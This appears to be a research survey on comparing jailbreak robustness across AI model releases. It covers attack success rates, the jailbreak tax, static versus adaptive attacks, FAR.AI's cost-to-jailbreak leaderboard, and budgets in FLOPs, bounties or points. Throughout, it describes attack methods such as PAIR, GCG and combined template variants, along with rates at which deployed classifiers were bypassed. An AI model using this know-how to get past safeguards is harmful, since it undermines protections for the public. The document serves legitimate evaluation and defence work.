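The mix of categories can reverse a comparison. Suppose Release A has a true success rate of 10% on biology requests and 50% on fraud, while Release B has 5% and 40%. Release B is better in both categories. But if biology makes up 80% of the requests for Release A and only 20% for Release B, their overall rates will be 18% and 33%, and Release B will look worse. Publishing the rate for each category solves this by letting readers apply the same weights to both releases. Such differences between categories are realistic, given that AISI's red team needed minutes for one harm category and hours for another on the same model.

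The right criterion also depends on the category of harm. Harassing text is itself the harm, so its correctness hardly matters, but a wrong answer about a weapon or a cyberattack may be useless. A tester who applies one criterion to every category will therefore overstate one kind of harm or understate the other.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack can make a model's answer worse, even if the answer is still detailed and on-topic. Souly and colleagues found early evidence that the attacks that most often got past refusals also tended to lower the quality of answers from a model with no safety training and GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

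Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. Grading instructions for a weapon takes expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

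$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under the PAIR attack, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a relative drop of 91%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. Larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to over 99% of the questions, but jailbreaking lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

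If jailbreaks made current models much less capable, a high ASR would often exaggerate the danger. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, found that they mostly don't. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five multiple-choice science tests. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's deployed classifier between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

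The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The highest taxes in the earlier study came from PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the input. Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks with fixed templates, so they didn't show that a stronger model would avoid the tax under a rewriting attack. If rewriting distorts the question, a more capable model may still answer the wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question intact, but it may not always have done so.

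The newer result deserves more weight when estimating risk from current models, because it covers much more capable models and most of its attacks came from experienced red teamers working against deployed safeguards. Attackers can also choose their method, so the average jailbreak tax over 28 attacks matters less than the lowest tax among those that get past the filters.

Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and used harmless questions, so their results can't show whether a jailbroken model still holds back on harmful ones. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tests that demand more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out a longer task, the jailbreaks they tried reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this performance loss when arguing that a model is safe.

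A comparison of releases has to consider how accurate the answers are as well as how often the model complies. Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 40% of requests from an older release, and 30% of those answers are correct. The same jailbreak gets answers to 20% of requests from a newer release, and 70% of those are correct. The newer release complies half as often, but it gives the attacker correct answers to 14% of requests, compared with 12% for the older one.

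If only correct answers count as successful jailbreaks, a model that never refuses but lacks the relevant knowledge would look robust. An evaluator with access to an unprotected version of each release can tell whether the release lacks the knowledge or resists the attack by using the unprotected version's answers as the standard.

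## Using the same attacks or the same effort on each release

After matching the attempts, access and success criteria for two releases, an evaluator can replay the same attacks on both to see whether old attacks still succeed. To measure how hard each release is to break now, the evaluator can instead give attackers the same budget for each and let them look for whatever works.

Replaying the same attacks on each release means using static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance. Spending equal effort on each release requires adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target system's answers. Some tests fall in between. For example, FAR.AI adapts public techniques to each model.

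In a recent replay, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unmodified and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that they call the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if 7.57 is a simple average over all eight, the gap for the five larger models averaged about zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

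Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for those three. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, the judge may have made errors, or the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. An evaluator could check the last possibility by rewriting harmless requests with the same techniques and counting the refusals. Of the four explanations, only robustness would also make it hard to find a new attack.

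### Why a fixed set favours the newer release

A set of published attacks is biased because people publish attacks that worked on some release available at the time. Developers also read these attacks and can train the next release to refuse them and its filters to recognise them, sometimes very quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes an automated system that updates a commercial filter whenever it confirms a new kind of jailbreak in live traffic. A tester who replays a year-old set therefore uses attacks that the newer release's developer has had a year to block.

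Suppose there are 10,000 ways to reword a harmful request, and 100 of them work on Release A. An attacker who picks them at random needs about 100 attempts to find one that works. Researchers publish 20 of the 100, and the developer blocks those 20 in Release B and changes nothing else. The ASR on the published set falls from 100% to 0%, but the other 80 rewordings still work, so the attacker needs about 125 attempts, up from 100. If a new feature in Release B also makes 20 rewordings work that failed on Release A, the attacker again needs about 100 attempts, and the ASR on the published set is still 0%.

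Reusing attacks that succeeded on an older release can make the newer one look more robust even if its developer has blocked none of them, because some attacks succeed once by luck and fail the next time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition and found that some failed even on the model they had originally broken. An evaluator who counts every attack as a success on the old release, and runs the set only on the new one, would find an improvement even if the two releases were the same model. Rerunning the set on both releases removes this error, but the attacks were still chosen because they worked on the older release.

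A fixed set of attacks also omits any invented after the set was made, so *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, recommends updating test sets as new jailbreak techniques appear. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which jailbreaks were popular during 2023, and found that the most popular ones changed over the year.

Keeping the attacks secret slows this ageing. Maple and colleagues withhold theirs to prevent misuse and to keep developers from preparing for the test. But their attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer can train against the same techniques without seeing the prompts.

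### When the attacks come from the newer release

The bias instead favors the older release if a red team develops its attacks on the newer release and then tries them on the older one. Suppose a team spends a week on Release B, the newer one, and finds 30 working attacks, of which 12 also work on Release A. The success rates of 100% on Release B and 40% on Release A make the older release look more robust. But the team discarded every idea that failed on Release B, including any that would have worked on Release A. A week spent attacking Release A might have produced 60 working attacks.

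A CAISI experiment from January 2025 shows how much tailoring an attack can matter, though it concerned agent hijacking rather than jailbreaking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for the upgraded model on one set of tasks and tried them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The 11% therefore greatly understated how vulnerable the upgraded model was to tailored attacks. Comparing the 81% with the older model's rate would also be unfair, because the testers had tailored the new attacks to the newer model.

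How well attacks carry over to other models depends on which model they come from. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When rerun on the other models, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

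An evaluator can therefore change a comparison by changing where the attacks come from. On the full set of 2,679 attacks, the attack success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL. On the 44 attacks originally aimed at Opus 4.5, the rate against that model was at least 50%, so it would have looked about as weak as the others. Those 44 make up less than 2% of the full set, which mostly tests whether attacks on weaker models also work on stronger ones.

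In the reruns, the same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Only the older model had been in the competition, so some of the attacks had been selected because they worked on it. The set contains at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were selected that way. Even if all 369 worked on the older model and none on the newer one, the rates on the remaining attacks would be about 36% and 19%, so the origin of the attacks can't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Pro resists this collection better, but the result doesn't show how long people would need to develop attacks specifically for it.

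Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer to another model if it is strong on the original model and if the two models represent text similarly internally. Successive releases from one developer may be more alike than releases from different developers. If so, attacks collected on a developer's old release would be a harder test for that developer's next release than for a competitor's release.

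### Low static scores under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that static tests can mislead. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against hijacking. For most of them, the original evaluations found attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The attack success rate against one defence was 2% with a standard set of static attacks and 96% with an automated search that used feedback from earlier attempts to improve the next ones.

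They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where they compared the two methods, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all. A low success rate for one automated attacker is therefore also weak evidence of robustness, even if that attacker adapts.

Part of the rise in success rates may come from extra attempts rather than adaptation. Another of the automated attacks, which trains a model to write better attacks, made 160 attempts on each test case, in 32 sessions of five rounds. A static attack with an independent 2% chance of success on each attempt would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 160 attempts. Giving the static attacks the same number of attempts would separate the two effects. Some evidence suggests that adaptation mattered, though. Against one defence, the attacker's scores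 stayed uniformly low at first, then jumped once it found a partial bypass to refine. Repetition alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

These results don't rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. They caution that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. They wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a well-resourced attacker, not how much effort breaking it took. Two defences that both fail 95% of the time could still differ greatly in the hours an attacker needs.

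An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), came closer to giving attackers equal effort. It tested four defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model, with 240 requests from HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Experienced red teamers had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model, while six automated attacks sent one message at a time. On three of the defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, CYGNET, the human success rate was 70.4%, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks.

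Two related defences, CYGNET and RR, also ranked differently in the human and automated tests. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the red teamers broke CYGNET more often.

The study can't show how much of the difference came from adaptation, because some of the automated attacks were adaptive too, and about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, while the automated attacks were limited to one. The human effort also wasn't entirely equal across defences. A second red teamer tried a request if the first had obtained a partial answer, so a defence that often gave partial answers faced more hours of attack than one that refused outright.

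### Test sets that change

Some researchers have tried to keep the convenience of a shared set of attacks while replacing the attacks regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran existing attack programs on four small open-weight models and kept the prompts that jailbroke the most models. They then used these prompts on every model they compared. A tester can renew the set by adding newer models or attacks and repeating the procedure.

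The set they selected for the highest success rate had an average ASR of 81.8% on models not used to build it, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. But it distinguished only 71.1% of pairs of models, meaning that their 95% intervals didn't overlap. A set balanced across the harmful requests had a lower average ASR, 73.3%, but distinguished 84.4% of pairs. The most successful attacks aren't necessarily the best for comparing releases, because an attack that works on nearly every release does little to show which is stronger.

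Other benchmarks change more continuously. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) regenerates its prompts as models improve. *MobileJailBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, focuses its search on tasks where attacks haven't yet succeeded and creates new tasks from the weaknesses it finds. This helps it find failures, but a test that has adapted to one release's weaknesses no longer compares that release fairly with another.

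Renewing a test also means that its old and new scores can't be compared directly. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes over time. In a price index, a change of basket can look like a change in prices. Suppose Release A scores 40% on the spring edition of a test and Release B scores 35% on the autumn edition. If Release A scores 60% when the tester reruns it on the autumn edition, Release B's advantage is 25 points rather than five. Without the rerun, the tester would miss most of the improvement because the autumn edition is harder.

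Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition about every three months, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. To measure progress between releases, the organisers would also need to keep some older models in each round.

### Repeatability and cost

Fixed sets remain useful despite their bias. A program can replay thousands of attacks overnight at little cost, and another evaluator can check the result using the same prompts. Fixed sets are also good for catching regressions, where a new release fails to block an attack its predecessor blocked, and for finding attacks that still work but should have stopped working. Replaying public jailbreaks before launch could have caught the one that worked unchanged on both DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

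Using the same attacks on both releases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 60 of 500 attacks succeed on Release A and 40 of 500 on Release B. If the releases were equally robust and each faced a different random sample of attacks, a gap at least that large would occur in about 3.5% of tests. Now suppose both faced the same 500 attacks, and 35 worked on both releases, 25 only on Release A and five only on Release B. If the releases were equally robust, the 30 attacks that worked on only one release should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to five would occur in only about one in 3,000 tests.

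Applying equal effort to each release takes more resources than reusing the same attacks, and the result is harder to repeat because it depends on who attacks. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the largest group of near-identical successful attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant submitted all of them. If that person hadn't entered, several models might have looked more robust. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order to spread the effort, but Opus 4.5 still received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600.

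The competition held by Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading such figures can be. Participants attacked six models with and without a filter called PromptGuard. For five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that only removes suspicious text is very unlikely to make a given attack more effective, so the higher rates more likely reflect differences in who attacked and how. The competition rewarded short attacks, so someone who had found a working one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

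Spending equal hours attacking each release doesn't guarantee equal effort. Evaluators also need comparable attackers and several independent runs, which adds to the cost. The added cost is the strongest practical argument for replaying a fixed set of attacks, but a replay doesn't measure how hard it is to find a new attack.

### A release that blocks every published attack

Suppose a replay of 200 published attacks succeeds 60 times on Release A (30%) and never on Release B (0%), but changing a few words in an attack often gets it past Release B's safeguards. Zero successes in 200 would normally put the true rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 200, so it doesn't cover the reworded ones.

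Now suppose comparable red teams attack each release in several timed runs, and take an average of 20 minutes to break Release A and 30 to break Release B. By this measure, Release B is only slightly harder to break. Both results are correct, because Release B stops people who can only copy a published attack, while people who can edit one need about ten more minutes to break it.

The equal-effort test could also miss the weakness. If a team tries a few published attacks, sees them fail and spends the rest of its time inventing a new one, it might take 20 hours and report that Release B is far more robust. A list of the attacks the team tried would help readers spot this.

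*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a more direct way to test whether a fix extends beyond the exact attack that prompted it. The developer edits a known jailbreak into several variations and gives them to different red teamers. For Release B, an evaluator could make ten variations of each published attack, or 2,000 in all. If 5% of the variations succeed and the successes are independent, about 40% of the published attacks have at least one working variation. If the successes are concentrated in as few attacks as possible, only 5% do. In the first case, many of the fixes block only particular wordings, while in the second, most of them hold up against small edits.

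The evaluator should run the same variations on Release A, since some edits will make an attack less effective. The evaluator can then reuse the 2,000 variations on later releases, but they will become less useful once developers have seen them, as with any fixed set of attacks.

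## Measuring attacker budget in money, computation or points

To give attackers equal effort on two releases, an evaluator needs a way to add up different kinds of effort. Suppose one team uses 40 hours of expert time and makes 200 attempts, while another uses one hour of an amateur's time, makes 50,000 attempts and rents a server. Neither budget is plainly larger. If the evaluator could express both in dollars, they could rank releases by cost to jailbreak, the estimated amount an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak that meets a stated criterion.

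Any single budget figure describes one assumed attacker, because the rates for converting attempts and expertise into a common unit differ between attackers. Someone with stolen accounts pays little for attempts, and someone who already has the expertise pays nothing extra for it.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated this cost for four developers' flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers, from FAR.AI, combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attack variants. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random from hundreds of millions of valid combinations. One experienced red teamer specified the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work but not tailoring them to any model. All the attacks were static, because adaptive ones would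 have cost too much at this scale.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every variant on every request would have cost too much, so each variant had to pass three stages in a domain to count as a universal jailbreak there.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
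| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The early stages discard few good variants. One that succeeds on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first.

The same attacks and requests went to every model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, calls the conditions identical. The settings were not quite identical. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning in the first stage, while Gemini and Grok ran at high. The limit on answer length was 128,000 tokens for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues think that more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, in which case the medium setting favoured the attacker. They found that the lowest length limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. Neither difference is likely to explain the results:

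| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain. The launch statement claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain tested, but no variant was universal in biology on that model.

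FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers' defences should withstand known or easily found combinations of these techniques in the five domains. FAR.AI set the standard at this level because several developers already deploy defences that meet it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

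### How the judge affects the counts

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the harmful content on a request-specific checklist it included. It didn't check whether the content was accurate. When FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

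The judge misses so many successes that the 75% threshold is much stricter in practice. With those error rates, a variant would need to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, so even a variant that always worked would score only 67% on average, below the threshold.

The judge can't fully explain the biology result, because ten expert variants did pass in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The judge must have missed fewer successes for some attacks than for others. Independent evidence also suggests strong protection in biology. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, each of the four developers' interfaces blocked at least 80% of them before the model generated anything. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on the four flagship models is weaker evidence of protection than the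 absence of chemical ones on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 23.6% may be too low. The labelled sample for Grok 4.3 and Gemini contained roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had passed and rejected, and 58 of the 206 rejected ones were real jailbreaks. If the judge passed only 10% of responses in a full test, and the share of real jailbreaks in each group stayed the same, it would miss about 72% of the real jailbreaks.

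Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the ranking, since the judge's miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar (24.7% and 23.0%). That is reasonable for those two models. But the sample contained no responses from Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, and no real jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models it did include, so it can't show how often the judge misses a successful jailbreak of any of these models.

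### What zero successes show

A search that finds nothing gives a censored result, but it still limits how common working variants can be. If a share *p* of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random draws would miss them all with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Zero successes in 1,000 draws therefore put the share below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

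The random search succeeded with 6.3% of variants on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini. Given the bound for the other two models, working variants were at least 21 times as common on Grok as on either of them, and at least six times as common on Gemini, which are differences too large to be explained by chance.

The bound applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques that the test would detect as universal. If the test detected only half of the universal combinations, the bound would double to 0.6%. The rule does not apply to the 500 expert variants, because they are not a random sample from a larger set.

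Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. A bound of this kind is a minimum for the average cost over many attackers, and a lucky one could spend far less. If one variant in 334 works, an attacker needs 334 draws on average, but about one attacker in ten will succeed within 35.

FAR.AI's headline also compares two different kinds of figure. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700. By the same arithmetic, the search on Gemini cost about $5,000. The $14,200 for Fable 5 comes from a more elaborate formula. If the search on Fable 5 had also cost $5,000, dividing that by three would give a bound of about $1,700, which is 29 times Grok's $58 rather than 245 times.

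### The cost formula

The formula, in the appendix to the leaderboard paper, imagines an attacker who takes variants in random order. The attacker tries each variant on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on enough further requests to be confident that it is universal. The search ends at the first variant to pass. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

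$$\text{cost}=c\times\big[k+s\,(m-k)\big]\times\frac{n}{W}\times R.$$

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, from the developer's price list and the number of tokens used.
- *k* is the number of attempts in the quick screen, 8 by default, and *s* is the average chance that a variant passes it.
- *m* is the number of attempts needed to confirm a variant. The default of 103 gives an 80% chance of accepting a variant whose true success rate is 85%, and a 5% chance of accepting one at 75%.
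- *n* is the number of variants tested, and *W* adds up each variant's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation. Before calculating the second chance, the formula marks down variants with success rates below 90% and gives no credit to those at 50% or less.
- *R* corrects for redundancy among the successful variants.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of variants pass the screen, *n* is 1,000, *W* is 40 and *R* is 2. Testing a variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tests 1,000/40 = 25 variants. The total cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 25 × 2, or about $44.

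The redundancy correction measures how many techniques each pair of successful variants shares. If ten equally good variants have nothing in common, *R* is 1. If every pair overlaps by half, the ten count as 1.8 independent successes and *R* is 5.5. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate weaknesses do. This makes sense for a developer, who might fix all ten versions at once. It is harder to justify as a measure of attacker effort, because someone drawing at random from a list with ten working variants will find one just as quickly whether or not the ten are similar.

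When no variant succeeds, *W* is zero and the cost is infinite, so the formula replaces *W* with 3, by the rule of three. The resulting bound should vary with each model's prices, but the paper gives $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5. It gives the same figure for an attacker who skips the screen. The figure is best read as a common ceiling for the test, so it can't be used to rank the models that reach it.

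### How stable the dollar figures are

Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings one at a time. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, and the other two stayed at the ceiling, but the amounts changed considerably. With no screen, the median cost across the five domains was $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini, or 3.6 times as much. With the default screen, the medians were $164 and $393, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio in the headline figures was 4.8.

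The ranking of domains is less stable than the ranking of models. In the launch statement, cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24. Under the formula, cyber costs $206, more than any other domain in which the search succeeded on Grok.

Raising the success threshold lowered the calculated cost, even though a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests also works on 60% and so shouldn't be cheaper to find. The cost fell because the formula counts the attempts needed to confirm statistically that a variant meets the threshold. With the default error rates, this takes about 142 attempts at a 60% threshold but only 25 at 90%. A real attacker who wants answers, and doesn't care whether the method is provably universal, can skip most of these attempts.

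Prices also affect the comparison. In the headline figures, Gemini is 4.8 times as expensive to jailbreak as Grok, but successful variants were only 3.5 times rarer on Gemini. The rest of the gap arises because each variant cost about 1.4 times as much on Gemini. If a developer doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would cost twice as much to jailbreak.

These dollar figures leave out the cost of the red teamer's hours and experience. The expert's variants succeeded 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random ones, so an attacker using them would typically need one or two variants instead of about 16. With the expert's variants, Grok had 1.7 times as many successes as Gemini, down from 3.5 times with random ones. The formula also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues offer the dollar figures as a relative measure for anyone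 without those tools.

### Earlier and later releases on the leaderboard

FAR.AI also tested three older models, which allows comparisons between releases from the same developer. In biology, ten expert variants were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more of them overall on the newer release. The developer seems to have strengthened robustness in biology without improving it in the other four domains.

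That pattern would fit a new biology filter. Grok 4.5's interface blocked over 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, but no cyber or explosives requests. FAR.AI doesn't give the same figures for Grok 4.3, so the filter may not be new. The two releases were also tested two weeks apart with different limits on answer length, although those limits appear to have had a tiny effect.

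Testers found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 or in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results can't show whether robustness rose, fell or stayed the same between each company's releases. If the true average cost were $20,000 for one release and $2 million for the next, both would be reported as "above $14,200".

A zero also does not mean that experts would struggle. AISI's red team had jailbroken an earlier version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Distinguishing these releases would require a harder test. More detailed results from the same test might also help, such as the share of individual attempts that succeeded or the number of variants that passed the first stage.

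### Computation

An attack's cost in money depends on price lists, so some researchers count computation instead. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step on a computer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the FLOPs used by the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. Processing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* FLOPs, so a 300-token answer from a model with eight billion parameters takes about 4.8 trillion FLOPs, or 4.8 TFLOPs.

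One measure of attacker budget is the average computation spent per request by the time half the requests have been jailbroken. The idea comes from cryptography, where the strength of a code is the work needed to break it. Unlike running time, the amount of computation doesn't depend on which chips the attacker uses, and an evaluator can convert it into electricity or money later.

One comparison is between Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and a version of it with extra safety training. Each attack could take up to ten steps per request.

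| Attack | TFLOPs to jailbreak half, original | TFLOPs to jailbreak half, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG, which needs the weights | Not reached | 189.0 |

The extra safety training increased the computation needed for two attacks and reduced it for the third. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests with the original model and 67% with the safety-trained one. Computation gives all three attacks a common unit, but which version is more robust still depends on the attack.

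Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open model available at each stage of its training. The computation needed to jailbreak half the requests with fixed templates fell from 52.4 TFLOPs after the first stage of instruction training to 40.9 after the second and 25.7 after the third.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. Jailbreaking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GCG took 20 times as much computation as jailbreaking the half-billion version. The larger model uses about 14 times as much computation per token, so most of the increase would have appeared even if both attacks had succeeded after the same number of steps. Someone who attacks through an API doesn't perform that computation and pays only what the developer charges.

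He and colleagues, who count attempts in their Fair ASR protocol, object to measuring budget in FLOPs for two reasons. Outsiders generally can't calculate FLOPs for closed models, because developers don't publish the necessary details. And equal computation can involve very different exposure to the target system. An attacker might use it all on a private copy of an open-weight model and send one finished prompt to the target, or send the target thousands of prompts and risk a ban. They make the same criticism of Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), who also combine the computation of all the models involved. He and colleagues concede that their own unit omits token use, prices and the labour of writing attacks by hand.

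FLOP counts also omit the labour of finding jailbreaks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack using zero FLOPs, because the count starts after someone has found them.

### Bounty prices

A bounty is a loose guide to the cost of finding a jailbreak. It partly reflects the skill and time the finder had to supply, but mostly what the developer was willing to pay. If a developer offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and someone claims it within a week, at least one person found the work worthwhile at that price. Their costs might have been $500, or they might have spent $30,000 worth of time to build their reputation.

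An unclaimed bounty is even harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or few skilled people may have tried. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how non-disclosure agreements, inconsistent reporting channels, and usage policies that forbid testing might keep a capable researcher from taking part or reporting results. Both have an interest in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI. But if terms differ between developers, the same $20,000 offer will attract different amounts of effort.

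Comparing bounties across releases would require the same reward, rules and duration, and similar participants. Anthropic's bounty programme for its classifier prototype paid only for partial successes, so its payouts don't measure the cost of a universal jailbreak.

### Points

A points system can include factors that have no obvious price. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators score the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. They add the scores to get the attack potential, which is higher for harder attacks.

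Here is how that approach might work for two jailbreaks, using an invented scale from 0 to 4 for each factor:

| Factor | Attack on Release A | Attack on Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (three months) | 0 (one day) |
| Expertise | 0 (amateur) | 4 (several experts) |
| Knowledge | 0 (public information) | 3 (internal design documents) |
| Opportunity | 3 (hundreds of accounts) | 0 (one account) |
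| Equipment | 0 (ordinary laptop) | 0 (ordinary laptop) |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

The totals are equal, but the releases are vulnerable to different people. Stricter account bans might stop the attack on Release A but would not affect the one on Release B. If the design documents leaked, Release B's total would fall to 4 with no change to the system. The scale also depends on a judgment that three months of an amateur's time is equal to a day's work by several experts.

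Developers have also proposed points systems for jailbreaks, though these rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. Two of its four scores concern effort: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and how much work and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack. The other two measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4.

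The total can't serve as a measure of robustness because it includes what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that takes the same effort on two releases will score higher on the more capable one. The score also depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

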